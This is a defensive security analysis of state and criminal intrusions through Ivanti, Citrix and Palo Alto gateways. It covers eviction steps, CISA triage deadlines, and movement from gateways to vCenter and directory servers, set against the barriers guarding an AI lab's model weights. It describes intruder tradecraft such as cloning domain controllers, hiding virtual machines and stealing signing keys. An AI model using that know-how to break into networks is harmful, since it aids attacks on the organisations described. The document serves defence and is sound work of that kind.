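On October 5, 2026, Volexity began investigating suspicious activity on a customer's network and traced it to an Ivanti gateway that had every update available for its version. Adair (2026) reports in *A Series of Unauthenticated Events* that an unknown intruder, UTA0576, had been breaking into the gateway since October 3. Help Net Security's *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* (2026) reported that another company, Defused, dated the earliest confirmed attack to October 1.

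UTA0576 got past the login, wrote a file it should not have been able to write, and then gained root access because a privileged part of the appliance trusted settings the intruder had changed. It left no web shell or other back door. It repeated the whole sequence for each command and received the result in the appliance's reply, so there was no separate connection for a monitor to detect.

UTA0576 did this by changing the memory of running programs, and it restored the stored settings afterward. The checker compares files, and the files were unchanged. UTA0576 also deleted the relevant log entries. Volexity reconstructed the attack from copies of the memory and disk, which Ivanti helped it collect, and from core dumps, the snapshots of memory that an appliance saves when a program crashes. The attack had caused some of those crashes.

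Ivanti disclosed the attacks on October 13 and said they had affected a limited number of customers. By then it had fixed the login bypass and the code-execution flaw, which share the number CVE-2026-104935, but not the flaw that gave root access. In late October it described two more flaws from the same attacks, and CISA added them to its catalog. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes CVE-2026-111357 as a missing authentication check that lets someone already on the appliance gain higher privileges. CVE-2026-118527 lets a logged-in user upload files because certain identifiers are predictable. Ivanti has now fixed all three.

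The victim's appliance was "fully patched" only in a narrow sense. Ivanti had found part of CVE-2026-104935 itself and fixed it in July in the newest line of its software, but it was still preparing the fix for older lines when the attacks began, according to Cybernews' *Ivanti's three-headed zero-day exploited in wild, CISA says patch now* (2026). For almost three months, anyone with enough skill could have compared the July release with the previous one to see what had changed. Nobody has shown that UTA0576 did so, but UNC5221 had probably learned from a patch in the same way in 2025, so vendors have good reason to fix all their supported versions at once.

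UTA0576 was mainly after credentials. Besides searching for administrators' passwords, it tried common passwords against many accounts and looked for BitLocker recovery keys, which unlock encrypted Windows disks. Clubic's *Des pirates exploitent trois failles dans les VPN Ivanti* reports that Volexity confirmed the theft of credentials and some directory data but couldn't tell whether the intruder had obtained any BitLocker keys. Volexity was highly confident that the intruder was preparing to spread through the network.

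Volexity judged from the choice of target that UTA0576 was a criminal rather than a spy, but it had only low confidence in that view. It confirmed only one victim, so the evidence is limited, and this case shouldn't count as state exploitation unless better evidence appears. The case does show that an intruder can control one of these appliances without leaving anything for the vendor's tool to find, and a state group could use the same approach.

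Volexity sells the memory-analysis software it used in the investigation, as iTnews pointed out, so it benefits when owners decide they need such software. But CISA gave much the same advice, urging owners to examine the appliance's memory and network traffic.

UTA0576 had no back door on the appliance, so a complete patch would have kept it from coming back the same way, but the stolen credentials would still have worked. With RESURGE, an owner could change every password and still have a back door on the appliance. Owners rarely know at first which kind of intruder they have, so eviction has to deal with both stolen credentials and back doors.

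### An eviction checklist

The steps below are in the order the lab would take them if it suspected a break-in through its Ivanti gateway. They draw on the response steps that CISA and its partners published in 2024 and on the later cases. The order matters because patching too early can destroy evidence, and changing passwords too early can give the intruder the new ones.

1. **Move the discussion elsewhere.** The people handling the response agree on phones or accounts that don't depend on the lab's network. An intruder with staff credentials may be able to read email about the plan.
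2. **Disconnect the gateway and leave it switched on.** This cuts off the intruder's route through the gateway. A restart would erase the memory, which in October 2026 held the best evidence.
3. **Copy the memory, then the disk and the logs.** If the gateway is a virtual machine, the lab can save its memory from the server that runs it. With a physical appliance it will probably need Ivanti. Reading the disk may also require Ivanti's help, as Volexity found in its first investigation, according to a repost of its report on malware.news.
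4. **Search everything the gateway could reach.** The lab looks for logins from the gateway's own address, new accounts, and web shells on internal servers. This also has to happen when the gateway shows no sign of a break-in, since both of Volexity's discoveries began with activity elsewhere on the network.
5. **Remove the intruder from those machines.** An intruder who still controls a desktop or a directory server can simply collect the replacement passwords.
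6. **Rebuild the gateway from a clean copy of the fixed software.** For a virtual appliance, the lab deletes the old machine and creates a new one. For a physical appliance, a factory reset is the minimum, and a lab worried about states has good reason to replace the hardware. Before restoring saved settings, someone needs to check them for unfamiliar accounts.
7. **Replace every secret the gateway held.** These include its certificates and private keys, any keys it uses to vouch for users, and the password of its directory account. The new directory account should have as few permissions as possible.
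8. **End all sessions and reset the passwords of everyone who logged in through it.** The lab should do this in one operation, so that the intruder can't use one working account to recover another. If the intruder could have reached a directory administrator's account, the reset has to cover the whole directory, along with any local administrator passwords and disk recovery keys stored there.
9. **Reconnect and keep watching.** The new gateway should be able to open only the outward connections it needs. An attempt to use an old password or token is a useful warning that the intruder is trying to return.

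This leaves 500 researchers at the lab without remote access, possibly for several days, so the lab will be tempted to rebuild the gateway and get everyone working again before investigating. If the intruder has already moved to another machine, the lab will then be sending new passwords through a network the intruder is still on.

Step 8 is also easy to underestimate. In 2024 the agencies advised assuming, until there was evidence to the contrary, that an intruder on an Ivanti gateway connected to Active Directory could also reach the directory. They warned that intruders could "trivially export" domain administrators' credentials during the initial compromise.

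### The forensic triage that CISA now requires

CISA distinguished between patching and eviction in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, the June 2026 order that set the three-day deadline for the most serious flaws. "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA wrote, as quoted in Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*. For flaws with the three-day deadline, federal civilian agencies must also quickly investigate whether anyone broke in before the patch, a step called forensic triage.

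CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into this group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A gateway faces the internet by design, so its worst flaws will usually fall into this group.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out the timetable that CISA's guidance for the directive recommends. The timetable starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog.

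| Hours since the catalog entry | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decides whether the flaw requires triage, calls in the response team and sets up separate communications |
| 2–24 | Copies memory and other evidence that would disappear, then installs the patch |
| 6–24 | Begins isolating affected systems, without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too soon |
| 24–48 | Looks for unauthorized access, movement to other machines, back doors and signs of data theft |
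| 48–72 | Writes a report with a timeline, findings and recommended next steps |

Triage only establishes whether an intruder is probably present. An agency that finds one still has to complete most of the checklist.

The timetable would be hard to keep on a closed appliance. To copy the memory within 24 hours, the lab would need a virtual appliance or an arrangement with the vendor made in advance. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They become binding on December 7, 2026, but CISA began setting them earlier. According to it-daily's *First case involving new CISA security requirement*, the first known case was a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to internal systems.

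The more serious weakness is starting late. CISA added CVE-2026-104935 to its catalog around October 13, at least ten days after the first attacks, and gave agencies until October 16 to patch and complete triage. By then UTA0576 had deleted log entries from the appliance that Volexity investigated. Elastio, which sells continuous monitoring and so has an obvious interest in the claim, argues that an owner can't reconstruct such a period unless something was recording at the time. The October case supports this. Volexity noticed the intruder within two days because it was already watching the customer's network.

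The Wiley note also says that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. Owners of Ivanti gateways had no patch for three weeks in January 2024. In October 2026, an agency that met CISA's deadline for CVE-2026-104935 still had a gateway exposed to the root-access flaw, which CISA gave agencies until November 2 to fix.

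## From the gateway to the systems behind it

A gateway stores no model weights and few documents, so a spy who breaks into one usually wants something further inside the network. Investigators call an intruder's progress from one machine to the next "lateral movement". At MITRE, a victim of the 2024 Ivanti attacks, an intruder took five days to get from an Ivanti gateway to the servers that ran a whole research network.

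### Four things an intruder can gain

An intruder who controls the lab's gateway can reach internal machines, because they already accept connections from it, but still has to log in to one or exploit a flaw in one. Credentials stolen at the gateway can provide that login. The intruder then has the same access as the account's owner, which may be only a researcher's own files or, for an administrator, nearly everything.

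Stolen session tokens and signing keys let an intruder impersonate users without their passwords. With a token, the intruder can only continue one researcher's login, but a signing key lets them forge login statements for other users until the lab replaces the key.

The virtualization layer is the most valuable target at a lab where every researcher works on a virtual desktop. A hypervisor is software that lets one physical server run many virtual machines. VMware's hypervisor is called ESXi, and administrators manage all their ESXi servers, known as hosts, from vCenter. If the lab uses both, breaking into the gateway doesn't by itself give an intruder control of vCenter. But an intruder who does gain that control can control all 500 desktops from the layer beneath them, where Mandiant warned in April 2026 that the usual security software is ineffective.

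### MITRE's research network, 2024

MITRE runs an unclassified research network called NERVE (Networked Experimentation, Research, and Virtualization Environment), which provides storage and computing for joint projects. On April 19, 2024, MITRE (2024) disclosed that a foreign state had broken into the network. The case is unusually useful because MITRE published its own technical account, including details that reflected badly on it.

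The dates below come from that account, partly as reported by SecurityWeek and by Dark Reading's *Chinese Hackers Deployed Backdoor Quintet to Down MITRE*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2023 | The intruder puts a web shell, ROOTROT, on MITRE's Ivanti appliance |
| January 4, 2024 | The intruder logs in to several NERVE accounts by remote desktop and reads bookmarks and shared files to learn the network's layout |
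| January 5 | The intruder uses administrator credentials to take control of the VMware infrastructure |
| January 7 | The intruder installs a back door, BRICKSTORM, and a web shell, BEEFLUSH |
| January 10 | Ivanti discloses the two zero-days that let the intruder in |
| January 11 | The intruder installs another web shell and prepares to take data out |
| January 19 | The intruder takes data out |
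| February to March | The intruder keeps its access |
| April | MITRE discovers the intrusion |

MITRE required multi-factor authentication, but the two Ivanti flaws let the intruder onto the appliance without logging in. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024), MITRE's third post on the breach, reports that the intruder then hijacked sessions that users had opened through the appliance, used them to move into the VMware environment, and took control of the hosts through a compromised administrator account. The intruder didn't need a second factor for the hijacked sessions because the users had already supplied theirs.

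With that control, the intruder created its own virtual machines. Administrators normally create machines through vCenter, which keeps an inventory of them. The intruder instead used a built-in VMware account to create its machines directly on the hosts, so they didn't appear in vCenter or the hosts' own web interface. It also changed a startup script so that the hidden machines would start whenever a host restarted.

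Each hidden machine had one network connection that could reach the internet and another to the administrative part of NERVE. This gave the intruder a way in that did not depend on MITRE's Ivanti appliance, so removing the appliance at that point would not have cut the intruder off.

### What failed at MITRE and what didn't

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said that MITRE had taken all the actions recommended by Ivanti and the US government, but that "they were clearly not enough". The advice concerned the appliance. It was not enough because, when it was first issued on January 10, the intruder had already controlled the VMware infrastructure for five days and no longer depended on the appliance.

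MITRE also acknowledged that it hadn't detected the intruder moving from the appliance into VMware, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED*. This was arguably the more serious failure, because earlier detection could have prevented the loss of data. Nobody could have patched an unknown flaw on December 31, but the intruder then spent about three months on the network and took data from it 19 days after the break-in.

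Clancy's proposed remedies included micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small parts and checks each connection between them. That might have stopped a hijacked user session from reaching the VMware systems. Crumpton and Clancy also recommended secure boot, which checks when a host starts that nobody has altered its startup software. After consulting VMware's security team, they called it the most effective countermeasure to the way the hidden machines restarted themselves. Secure boot wouldn't have stopped the intruder from creating those machines.

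MITRE found no indication that the intruder had affected its main corporate network or its partners' systems. The boundary protecting them may have held, but MITRE didn't say in its announcement whether the intruder tried to cross it.

After working with law enforcement and the security company CrowdStrike, MITRE attributed the breach to a Chinese state adversary. It was more careful about naming a group, and Dark Reading withdrew an attribution to UNC5221 (now called Armory Castle) at MITRE's request. However, Crumpton and Clancy write that the intruder's behavior "aligns with" that group's.

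### BRICKSTORM and 393 days

In September 2025 Google described a much larger espionage campaign that used BRICKSTORM. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) draws on intrusions in the United States that Mandiant had been investigating since March. Most of the victims it mentions are law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and online software providers. It attributes the campaign to UNC5221 and closely related groups, all with suspected links to China.

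The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average. The report doesn't give the number of intrusions behind that figure, which also leaves out any that nobody has found yet. But even if the figure is only rough, it means that if the lab kept its logs for a year, it would in an average case have deleted the record of the break-in four weeks before discovering the intrusion.

Many of the victims were in that position, so Mandiant often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in. It found a zero-day in at least one case and signs of early activity on other internet-facing appliances. The intruders therefore probably got in through gateways and similar machines in much of this campaign, but the evidence doesn't establish this in each case.

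The next step, from the appliance to vCenter, is better documented. In multiple cases the intruders put BRICKSTORM on a network appliance, then logged in to vCenter with valid credentials, which malware on the appliance had probably captured, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw in vCenter. On one vCenter server they added a program called BRICKSTEAL that could record the usernames and passwords of people logging in. These people tend to be administrators with wide powers elsewhere, so their passwords would help the intruders get into other systems.

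The intruders took data that should interest an AI lab. They read the email of key people, in some cases developers and system administrators. In multiple cases they also used legitimate credentials to log in to internal code stores and download whole repositories. Google thought stolen technology could help the intruders find new zero-days.

The campaign was also hard to end. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a copy of BRICKSTORM on a vCenter server, with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead. A lab that rebuilt its gateway and declared the intruder gone after several quiet weeks could have missed it. In several other cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM themselves, and investigators found it only in old backups.

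### Copying a machine without switching it on

vCenter can copy any virtual machine it manages, which administrators do all the time for backups and testing. In at least two of the BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used this feature to copy especially sensitive servers, including domain controllers (the servers that hold a Windows directory), identity providers and secret vaults, which store passwords and keys.

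An intruder can copy a domain controller in minutes. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder started copying at 03:37, had a complete copy by 03:42, and deleted the copy at 04:05.

The original server probably had security software, but the copied software never ran because the intruder never switched the copy on. The intruder could open the copy's disk as if it were a folder and take the file that holds the directory. At the lab, that file would contain a scrambled form of every researcher's password, including those of people who hadn't logged in for months. Intruders can crack many scrambled passwords and can use some without cracking them. Recording passwords on the gateway would take much longer and yield fewer of them.

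### From BeyondTrust to vCenter, 2026

In August 2026 Armory Castle broke into an appliance running BeyondTrust Remote Support, which technicians use to see and control other people's computers. Much like a gateway for ordinary staff, it accepts connections from the internet, relays sessions to internal machines and stores credentials for them. The group used a zero-day, CVE-2026-102764, which BeyondTrust fixed on October 8 and disclosed a week later.

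According to Coker, citing Google's report, the group installed a web shell on the appliance and gained root access, which put every credential that the appliance stored or passed on within the group's reach. It also raised a compromised account's permissions from "No Access" to "Administrator". This let it start a remote session on any machine in the appliance's list, as a technician would. It used the product's file-transfer feature to take software inventories from a user's desktop, and a tunnel called BARECLAW to send its traffic through the appliance.

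The group moved on to internal Linux appliances that had no security software, and from there attacked vCenter with BONESAW, a tool that exploited a second zero-day, CVE-2026-123890. The flaw let anyone who could reach vCenter's directory service over the network obtain an administrator's session without a password. Keeping vCenter off the internet, which many owners regard as its main protection, didn't stop the group because it was already inside the network. Cyber Security 360's *VMware vCenter, zero-day sfruttata da settembre* (2026) concludes that limiting vCenter to the internal network isn't enough by itself.

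BONESAW created a new administrator account and copied vCenter's directory database, which contains the key that vCenter uses to sign login statements. SAWSNAKE can extract such a key and use it to forge statements. Google researchers quoted by Help Net Security say this lets an intruder "bypass MFA, and impersonate any user", which presumably means any user of the systems that trust vCenter's login service. A system that relies on a different identity provider should reject the forged statements.

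Besides forging logins, the group took the Active Directory database directly from the disk of a Windows virtual machine on an ESXi host, without having to log in to Windows. It moved the files to the BeyondTrust appliance, and Google thinks the group probably sent them out of the network from there.

Prompt patching wouldn't have prevented this. The vCenter server that the group attacked in early September already had the fix for a similar flaw, which Broadcom, VMware's owner, had disclosed on July 29. Broadcom didn't release a fix for the flaw the group used until November 19, and it offered no workaround. Installing that fix doesn't invalidate a stolen signing key. Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access* (2026) advises owners who find signs of a break-in to replace the keys and administrator credentials too.

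vCenter's built-in firewall was a weak defense because anyone with access to the appliance's management interface can switch it off, and the group had gained that access. Google's advice on BeyondTrust follows the same logic. Owners should block incoming traffic at a separate firewall rather than in the appliance's own settings, which an intruder with root access could change.

Charles Carmakal said that Google and Mandiant had investigated multiple incidents involving the vCenter flaw, but their report details only one. That incident shows that attackers can get all the way from an internet-facing appliance to the directory, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed.

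### Other groups that target virtualization

Suspected Chinese groups other than Armory Castle have attacked this layer. According to Mandiant, UNC3886 had been exploiting a different vCenter zero-day since late 2021, and VMware didn't patch it until October 2023. CrowdStrike says that a group it calls Warp Panda typically breaks in through internet-facing devices and then moves to vCenter. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Warp Panda exploited a flaw in VMware's hypervisor, which greatly reduced the record of its actions.

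From mid-2024, a cluster that Google calls UNC6201 exploited a zero-day in Dell's RecoverPoint, which backs up virtual machines. The flaw was a password that Dell had built into the product. The intruders also added temporary, hidden network connections to virtual machines so they could move around unnoticed, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026). The Hacker News' *Dell RecoverPoint for VMs Zero-Day CVE-2026-22769 Exploited Since Mid-2024* (2026) reported that Google knew of fewer than a dozen victims in February 2026 but said it didn't know the campaign's full scale.

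These four groups may not be entirely separate. UNC6201, Warp Panda and Armory Castle all use BRICKSTORM, and CrowdStrike and Google divide activity into groups differently. Google treats UNC6201 and Armory Castle as distinct but notes that they overlap.

### The barriers between the lab's gateway and its weights

An intruder on the lab's gateway who wants the weights has to get past several barriers, though not necessarily all of them.

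The first is the firewall rules behind the gateway. At MITRE, the intruder got from the Ivanti appliance into the VMware environment, so either there was no barrier between them or it was too weak to stop a hijacked session. The lab's rules should at least block the gateway from connecting directly to vCenter.

MITRE's second factor failed because the intruder took over sessions that were already open. The lab's hardware key leaves a similar weakness, even if each desktop requires separate authentication through an identity provider.

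If an intruder controls one researcher's desktop, the hypervisor is meant to keep them out of the host and everyone else's desktops. In December 2025 the security company Huntress saw intruders, who had probably entered through a SonicWall VPN appliance, use a tool designed to break out of a virtual machine and install a back door on the host. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploit VMware ESXi Zero-Days to Escape Virtual Machines* (2026) reports that the tool exploited three flaws Broadcom had disclosed nine months earlier, and that its developers may have had it ready more than a year before that disclosure.

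Huntress's monitoring, rather than the separation between desktop and host, stopped the intrusion before its final stage. The tool contained Chinese text, but Huntress thought the intrusion might have ended in ransomware, so the incident isn't good evidence of state activity.

vCenter is the barrier with the worst record. Intruders got past its login with captured passwords in the BRICKSTORM campaign and with a zero-day in 2026. At the lab, an intruder there could take a snapshot of a researcher's running desktop, which can include the contents of its memory, and search it for the keys or tokens that her programs use to reach the weights cluster.

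An intruder who controls vCenter could also undo the benefit of a separate identity provider. If the provider runs as a virtual machine managed from vCenter, the intruder can copy it, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did with such servers. The copy may contain the key that signs everyone's login statements. Keeping that key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, would prevent the theft. So would running the provider on a machine that vCenter doesn't manage.

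| Barrier at the lab | Closest case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules behind the gateway | MITRE, 2024 | Absent or insufficient |
| Second factor at login | MITRE, 2024 | Failed against hijacked sessions |
| Separation between a desktop and its host | SonicWall intrusion, 2025 | Attacked, but Huntress stopped the intrusion |
| vCenter's login | BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Failed against captured credentials |
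| vCenter's login, with patches up to date | Armory Castle, 2026 | Failed against a zero-day |
| Security software on sensitive servers | BRICKSTORM, 2025 | Bypassed by copying the servers |
| Boundary around a separate network | MITRE, 2024 | Held or wasn't tested |
| The weights cluster's own login | None | No public test among these cases |

None of these intruders is known to have reached a cluster holding frontier model weights. The closest parallel is the boundary between NERVE and MITRE's corporate network. The code repositories that the BRICKSTORM intruders copied are a less encouraging parallel, because stolen logins were enough to open them.

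The lab can better isolate its cluster by running it on physical servers that vCenter doesn't control, with administrator accounts that exist nowhere else. An intruder who copied every virtual machine would then still not have the weights. But researchers need to work with the cluster from their desktops, and an intruder who controls a desktop can use whatever access its owner has. If the owner's account can read the complete weights, the remaining obstacle is getting such a large file out of the network, and a limit on outgoing data could make that much slower.

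## How often states have had a way in

Between January 2020 and November 2026, at least one intruder had a working zero-day for NetScaler on at least 136 days, and for Ivanti's gateways on at least 103. Installing every available update would not have protected a gateway on those days, although a workaround sometimes would have. Both totals are calculated from the dates in the table below, and no investigator has published either.

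### The campaigns side by side

Each period runs from the first known exploitation to the first release that blocked the exploit on the versions under attack. Where investigators give only a month or part of a month, the period starts on the last day of that range, so "early May" becomes May 10.

In the last column, "strong" means a government has formally blamed a state or its hackers. "Moderate" means investigators who examined the intrusions suspect a particular country. "Weak" means either that a state is suspected but the country is not identified, or that the suspicion is based only on resemblance.

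| Flaw | First known exploitation | Disclosure | First complete fix | Days open | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrix, CVE-2019-19781 | January 11, 2020 | December 17, 2019 | January 19, 2020 | 8 | Strong, but for use after the first patches |
| Citrix, CVE-2023-3519 | June 2023 | July 18, 2023 | July 18, 2023 | 18 | Weak |
| Citrix Bleed | Late August 2023 | October 10, 2023 | October 10, 2023 | 40 | Weak |
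| Citrix, CVE-2025-6543 | Early May 2025 | June 25, 2025 | June 25, 2025 | 46 | None |
| CitrixBleed 2 | May 2025 | June 17, 2025 | June 17, 2025 | 17 | None |
| Citrix, CVE-2026-88772 | September 3, 2026, at the latest | September 27, 2026 | September 27, 2026 | 24 | Weak |
| Pulse Secure, CVE-2021-22893 | Before April 20, 2021 | April 20, 2021 | May 3, 2021 | 13 | Moderate (China) |
| Ivanti, CVE-2023-46805 and CVE-2024-21887 | December 3, 2023 | January 10, 2024 | January 31, 2024 | 59 | Moderate (China) |
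| Ivanti, CVE-2025-0282 | Mid-December 2024 | January 8, 2025 | January 8, 2025 | 19 | Moderate (China) |
| Ivanti, CVE-2026-104935 | October 1, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | October 13 for the way in, by November 2 for root access | 12 | None, probably criminal |

The open periods for the two Citrix flaws of spring 2025 overlap, so the total counts the shared days once. NetScaler was open on about one day in 19 over the whole period, and Ivanti's gateways on about one in 25. The open days were clustered. Citrix has no dated zero-day in 2021, 2022 or 2024, but it had 58 open days between the end of June and October 10, 2023.

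Investigators suspect Chinese groups in three of the four Ivanti campaigns, and those three account for 91 of the 103 days. For CVE-2025-0282, they base this largely on the malware. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders used the Spawn malware family, which Mandiant had earlier tied to a Chinese espionage group. It also reported that Mandiant believed with medium confidence that this group was part of what is now Armory Castle.

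There is much less evidence for Citrix. Mandiant suspected a state in the September 2026 case, which covers 24 days, but named no country. A CISA official said that states were using Citrix Bleed but didn't say whether they had started before the patch. In 2020, APT41 sent its first test a day after the first patches came out, when some versions still had no patch.

In December 2022 Citrix fixed CVE-2022-27518, which intruders were already exploiting, and the US National Security Agency published advice on finding APT5 on Citrix appliances. This case has a stronger link to a state, but it adds nothing to the total because neither Citrix nor the agency gave a date for the first attack.

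### What the dates leave out

One earlier start date could change these totals greatly. CISA dates the first Pulse Secure compromises to June 2020 or earlier, but the table counts only the 13 days after the zero-day was disclosed, because nobody knows when the intruders began using it. If they had it from the end of June 2020, Ivanti's total would rise from 103 days to 397.

Some exploitation will never be dated. The Hacker News' *SonicWall SMA Zero-Days Exploited Before Disclosure to Gain Root Access* (2026) describes an intrusion into two SonicWall gateways. On one, investigators found a file the intruder had written on June 22. The other held much less evidence, and it had restarted on July 2, which wiped whatever the intruder had kept in its memory. If the victim had owned only the second gateway, investigators might have missed the June date.

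The totals also stop on the day each fix was released, but a gateway stays exposed until its owner installs the fix, and one day of exposure is enough for an intruder. If the lab took a week to install each fix, that would add 35 days to the Citrix total and 28 to Ivanti's.

Not every customer was vulnerable on every day counted. For example, CVE-2026-88772 needed DTLS. In October 2026 Ivanti's 22.7 versions didn't have the flaw, according to iTnews, and owners who had installed the July release of the newest line already had the fix. So the totals are lower bounds for each product line, but may be too high for a particular appliance. Nobody has published how many appliances had the vulnerable setup on each date.

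They also can't show whether a state would have chosen a given target. In January 2024, after 38 days of known exploitation, investigators knew of fewer than ten affected Ivanti customers, while roughly 28,500 gateways were online. The risk to a randomly chosen owner in those weeks was small. It was presumably far higher for defense companies and research organizations, and an AI lab with valuable weights is more like them than like a randomly chosen owner. However, no public data let us estimate the probability of an attack on such a lab.

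### What the yearly counts add

Four regular publications count exploited flaws or breaches across the whole industry, and each draws on a different set of cases.

| Source | Count | How it gathers cases |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalog | 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year | Adds a flaw once there is reliable evidence of exploitation and a remedy |
| Google's zero-day review | 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 43 of them in business products | Combines Google's own discoveries with reliable public reports |
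| Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 | Exploits began 32% of the intrusions with a known way in | Draws on Mandiant's investigations for clients in 2025 |
| Verizon's 2025 breach report | Exploits began 20% of breaches, and 22% of that exploitation hit VPNs and other edge devices | Pools 12,195 confirmed breaches from Verizon, partners and public records |

Mandiant's figure is probably higher than Verizon's partly because organizations hire Mandiant for serious intrusions, while Verizon's data also includes many routine ones. The most useful number for a gateway's owner is Verizon's 22%, up from 3% a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from a few very large campaigns rather than a lasting change.

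None of the four gives the chance that a gateway will be breached in a year. Calculating that would require knowing how many gateways were at risk and how many were breached, including those where nobody noticed.

Satnam Narang of Tenable estimates that advanced persistent threat groups account for about two-thirds of threat activity against NetScaler, but his statement, as Help Net Security quotes it, doesn't explain what counts as activity. If Tenable counted each known pairing of a group with a flaw, a spy group that broke into three organizations would count as much as a criminal group that broke into 300. Intruders nobody has identified may not be counted at all.

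Tenable sells software for finding vulnerable machines, so it gains when customers worry about states, but that doesn't make its estimate wrong. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege*, a joint analysis with the security company SentinelOne, however, warned against treating edge devices as only a nation-state problem. It examined 93 pairings of a flaw with the group that used it, and found that state groups and criminals converge on the same devices. The two-thirds figure reasonably supports the claim that states repeatedly target NetScaler, but not the claim that state hackers are present on two-thirds of compromised gateways.

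### Do these products only look worse?

Citrix and Ivanti products are common and many skilled people watch them, so researchers find more flaws in them and investigators notice more attacks. The many patch analyses and decoy machines devoted to NetScaler suggest this level of attention. A small vendor may have a spotless record only because nobody is examining its products.

This is a good reason not to conclude that Citrix and Ivanti write worse software than their competitors, but size alone doesn't explain the record. By the Censys and Unit 42 counts, NetScaler is about one and a half times as common as Ivanti's gateways, but Ivanti's total of open days is about three-quarters of Citrix's, and the links between states and attacks on its gateways are stronger.

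The objection also gives the lab little reassurance. If a state invests in NetScaler exploits because NetScaler is common, that popularity makes the product more dangerous to own. Popularity also has some benefits, because researchers watch common products more closely. Volexity noticed the October 2026 attack on Ivanti within two days, and Ivanti had a fix for the login bypass eight days later. On an obscure product, the same attack might have run for months and been missing from the statistics.

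### Would another vendor have been safer?

The lab could replace its NetScaler with a firewall from Palo Alto Networks, a large competitor that makes a gateway called GlobalProtect. In late October 2026 an intruder gained root control of 24 Palo Alto firewalls and one server that manages them.

The intruder got in through PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP. PAN-OS, the operating system on these firewalls, uses PHP for the web pages where administrators change settings. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* dates both PHP's own fixes and Palo Alto's first warning to October 21. A day later Palo Alto still had no fixed version of PAN-OS, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). The attacks came on October 23 and 24, and Palo Alto did not fix some versions until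 October 30.

The security company Dream found the intruder's files and published its findings in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). PHP2Shell gave the intruder only a restricted account on the firewall. To gain root access, the intruder added an exploit for Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. The whole sequence took less than 15 minutes.

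Dream withheld the vendor's name, but Infosecurity Magazine identified it as Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 verified the findings on October 29. The intruder had started with a list of about 19,000 internet-facing firewalls and narrowed it to 240 by country and software version. The exploit worked on 24 of them. The intruder left a web shell on 22 of those and did nothing more to them.

The other two belonged to an organization affiliated with the US government. The intruder went from one of them to the server that managed all the organization's firewalls and held their settings and credentials, then stole credentials from the organization's Active Directory. Dream couldn't tell whether the intruder had also succeeded in creating hidden accounts or stealing the key that signs SAML statements. Intruders took much the same route inward from Citrix and Ivanti gateways.

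Dream suspects a Chinese state group but doesn't name one. Its reasons include the choice of countries (the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea) and the use of Chinese AI models and a Chinese search engine for internet-facing machines. The tools are weak evidence because people outside China can use them too. The attackers' focus on one government network is better evidence of espionage. Help Net Security reported that Kevin Beaumont also knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell against Palo Alto firewalls, so a compromised firewall from that week isn't by itself evidence of Chinese involvement.

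The case is weaker evidence against changing vendor than it seems, because the flaw was in the management pages, not the gateway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that GlobalProtect was unaffected and that about 0.02% of the company's customer devices were both exposed and affected. Even without a patch, this attack would have failed if the lab had kept its management pages off the internet, but the lab can't do that with a gateway's login page.

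In April 2024 Volexity found that an intruder it thought was probably state-backed had been exploiting a zero-day in Palo Alto's GlobalProtect, CVE-2024-3400, since at least March 26. Palo Alto released its first fixes on April 14, 19 days later. A lab that had switched from Ivanti to GlobalProtect that February, after CISA's disconnection order, would have been using it during these attacks.

Other vendors' gateways are not obviously safer. SonicWall's had zero-days in June and July 2026, and attackers were crashing Cisco firewalls through the firewalls' remote-access VPN in October. Moore (2025) reported that a nation-state actor stole source code from F5, another gateway maker, which could help the thieves find flaws.

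Different brands can also share parts. PHP2Shell led Fortinet and Cisco to check their products at the same time as Palo Alto. Fortinet soon found that the system that runs its firewalls was not affected, while Cisco was still checking 31 products and services on October 22. The newer PAN-OS versions that Dream examined ran PHP 8.0.30, part of a release line that no longer gets security updates from the PHP project. A buyer who compares gateways by their past flaws would be unlikely to notice the outdated PHP.

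Changing vendors can still make sense, for instance if the current one leaves older versions unpatched for months or provides no way to restore an appliance from a clean copy. But the difference between 136 days and 103 is too small, and the start dates too uncertain, to justify choosing one product over another. After switching, the lab would still have a machine that accepts requests from strangers and holds staff credentials.

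### Is AI shortening the time to an exploit?

AI has helped researchers find flaws and has probably helped attackers write tools, but no public case involving these gateways shows that AI made an exploit available sooner.

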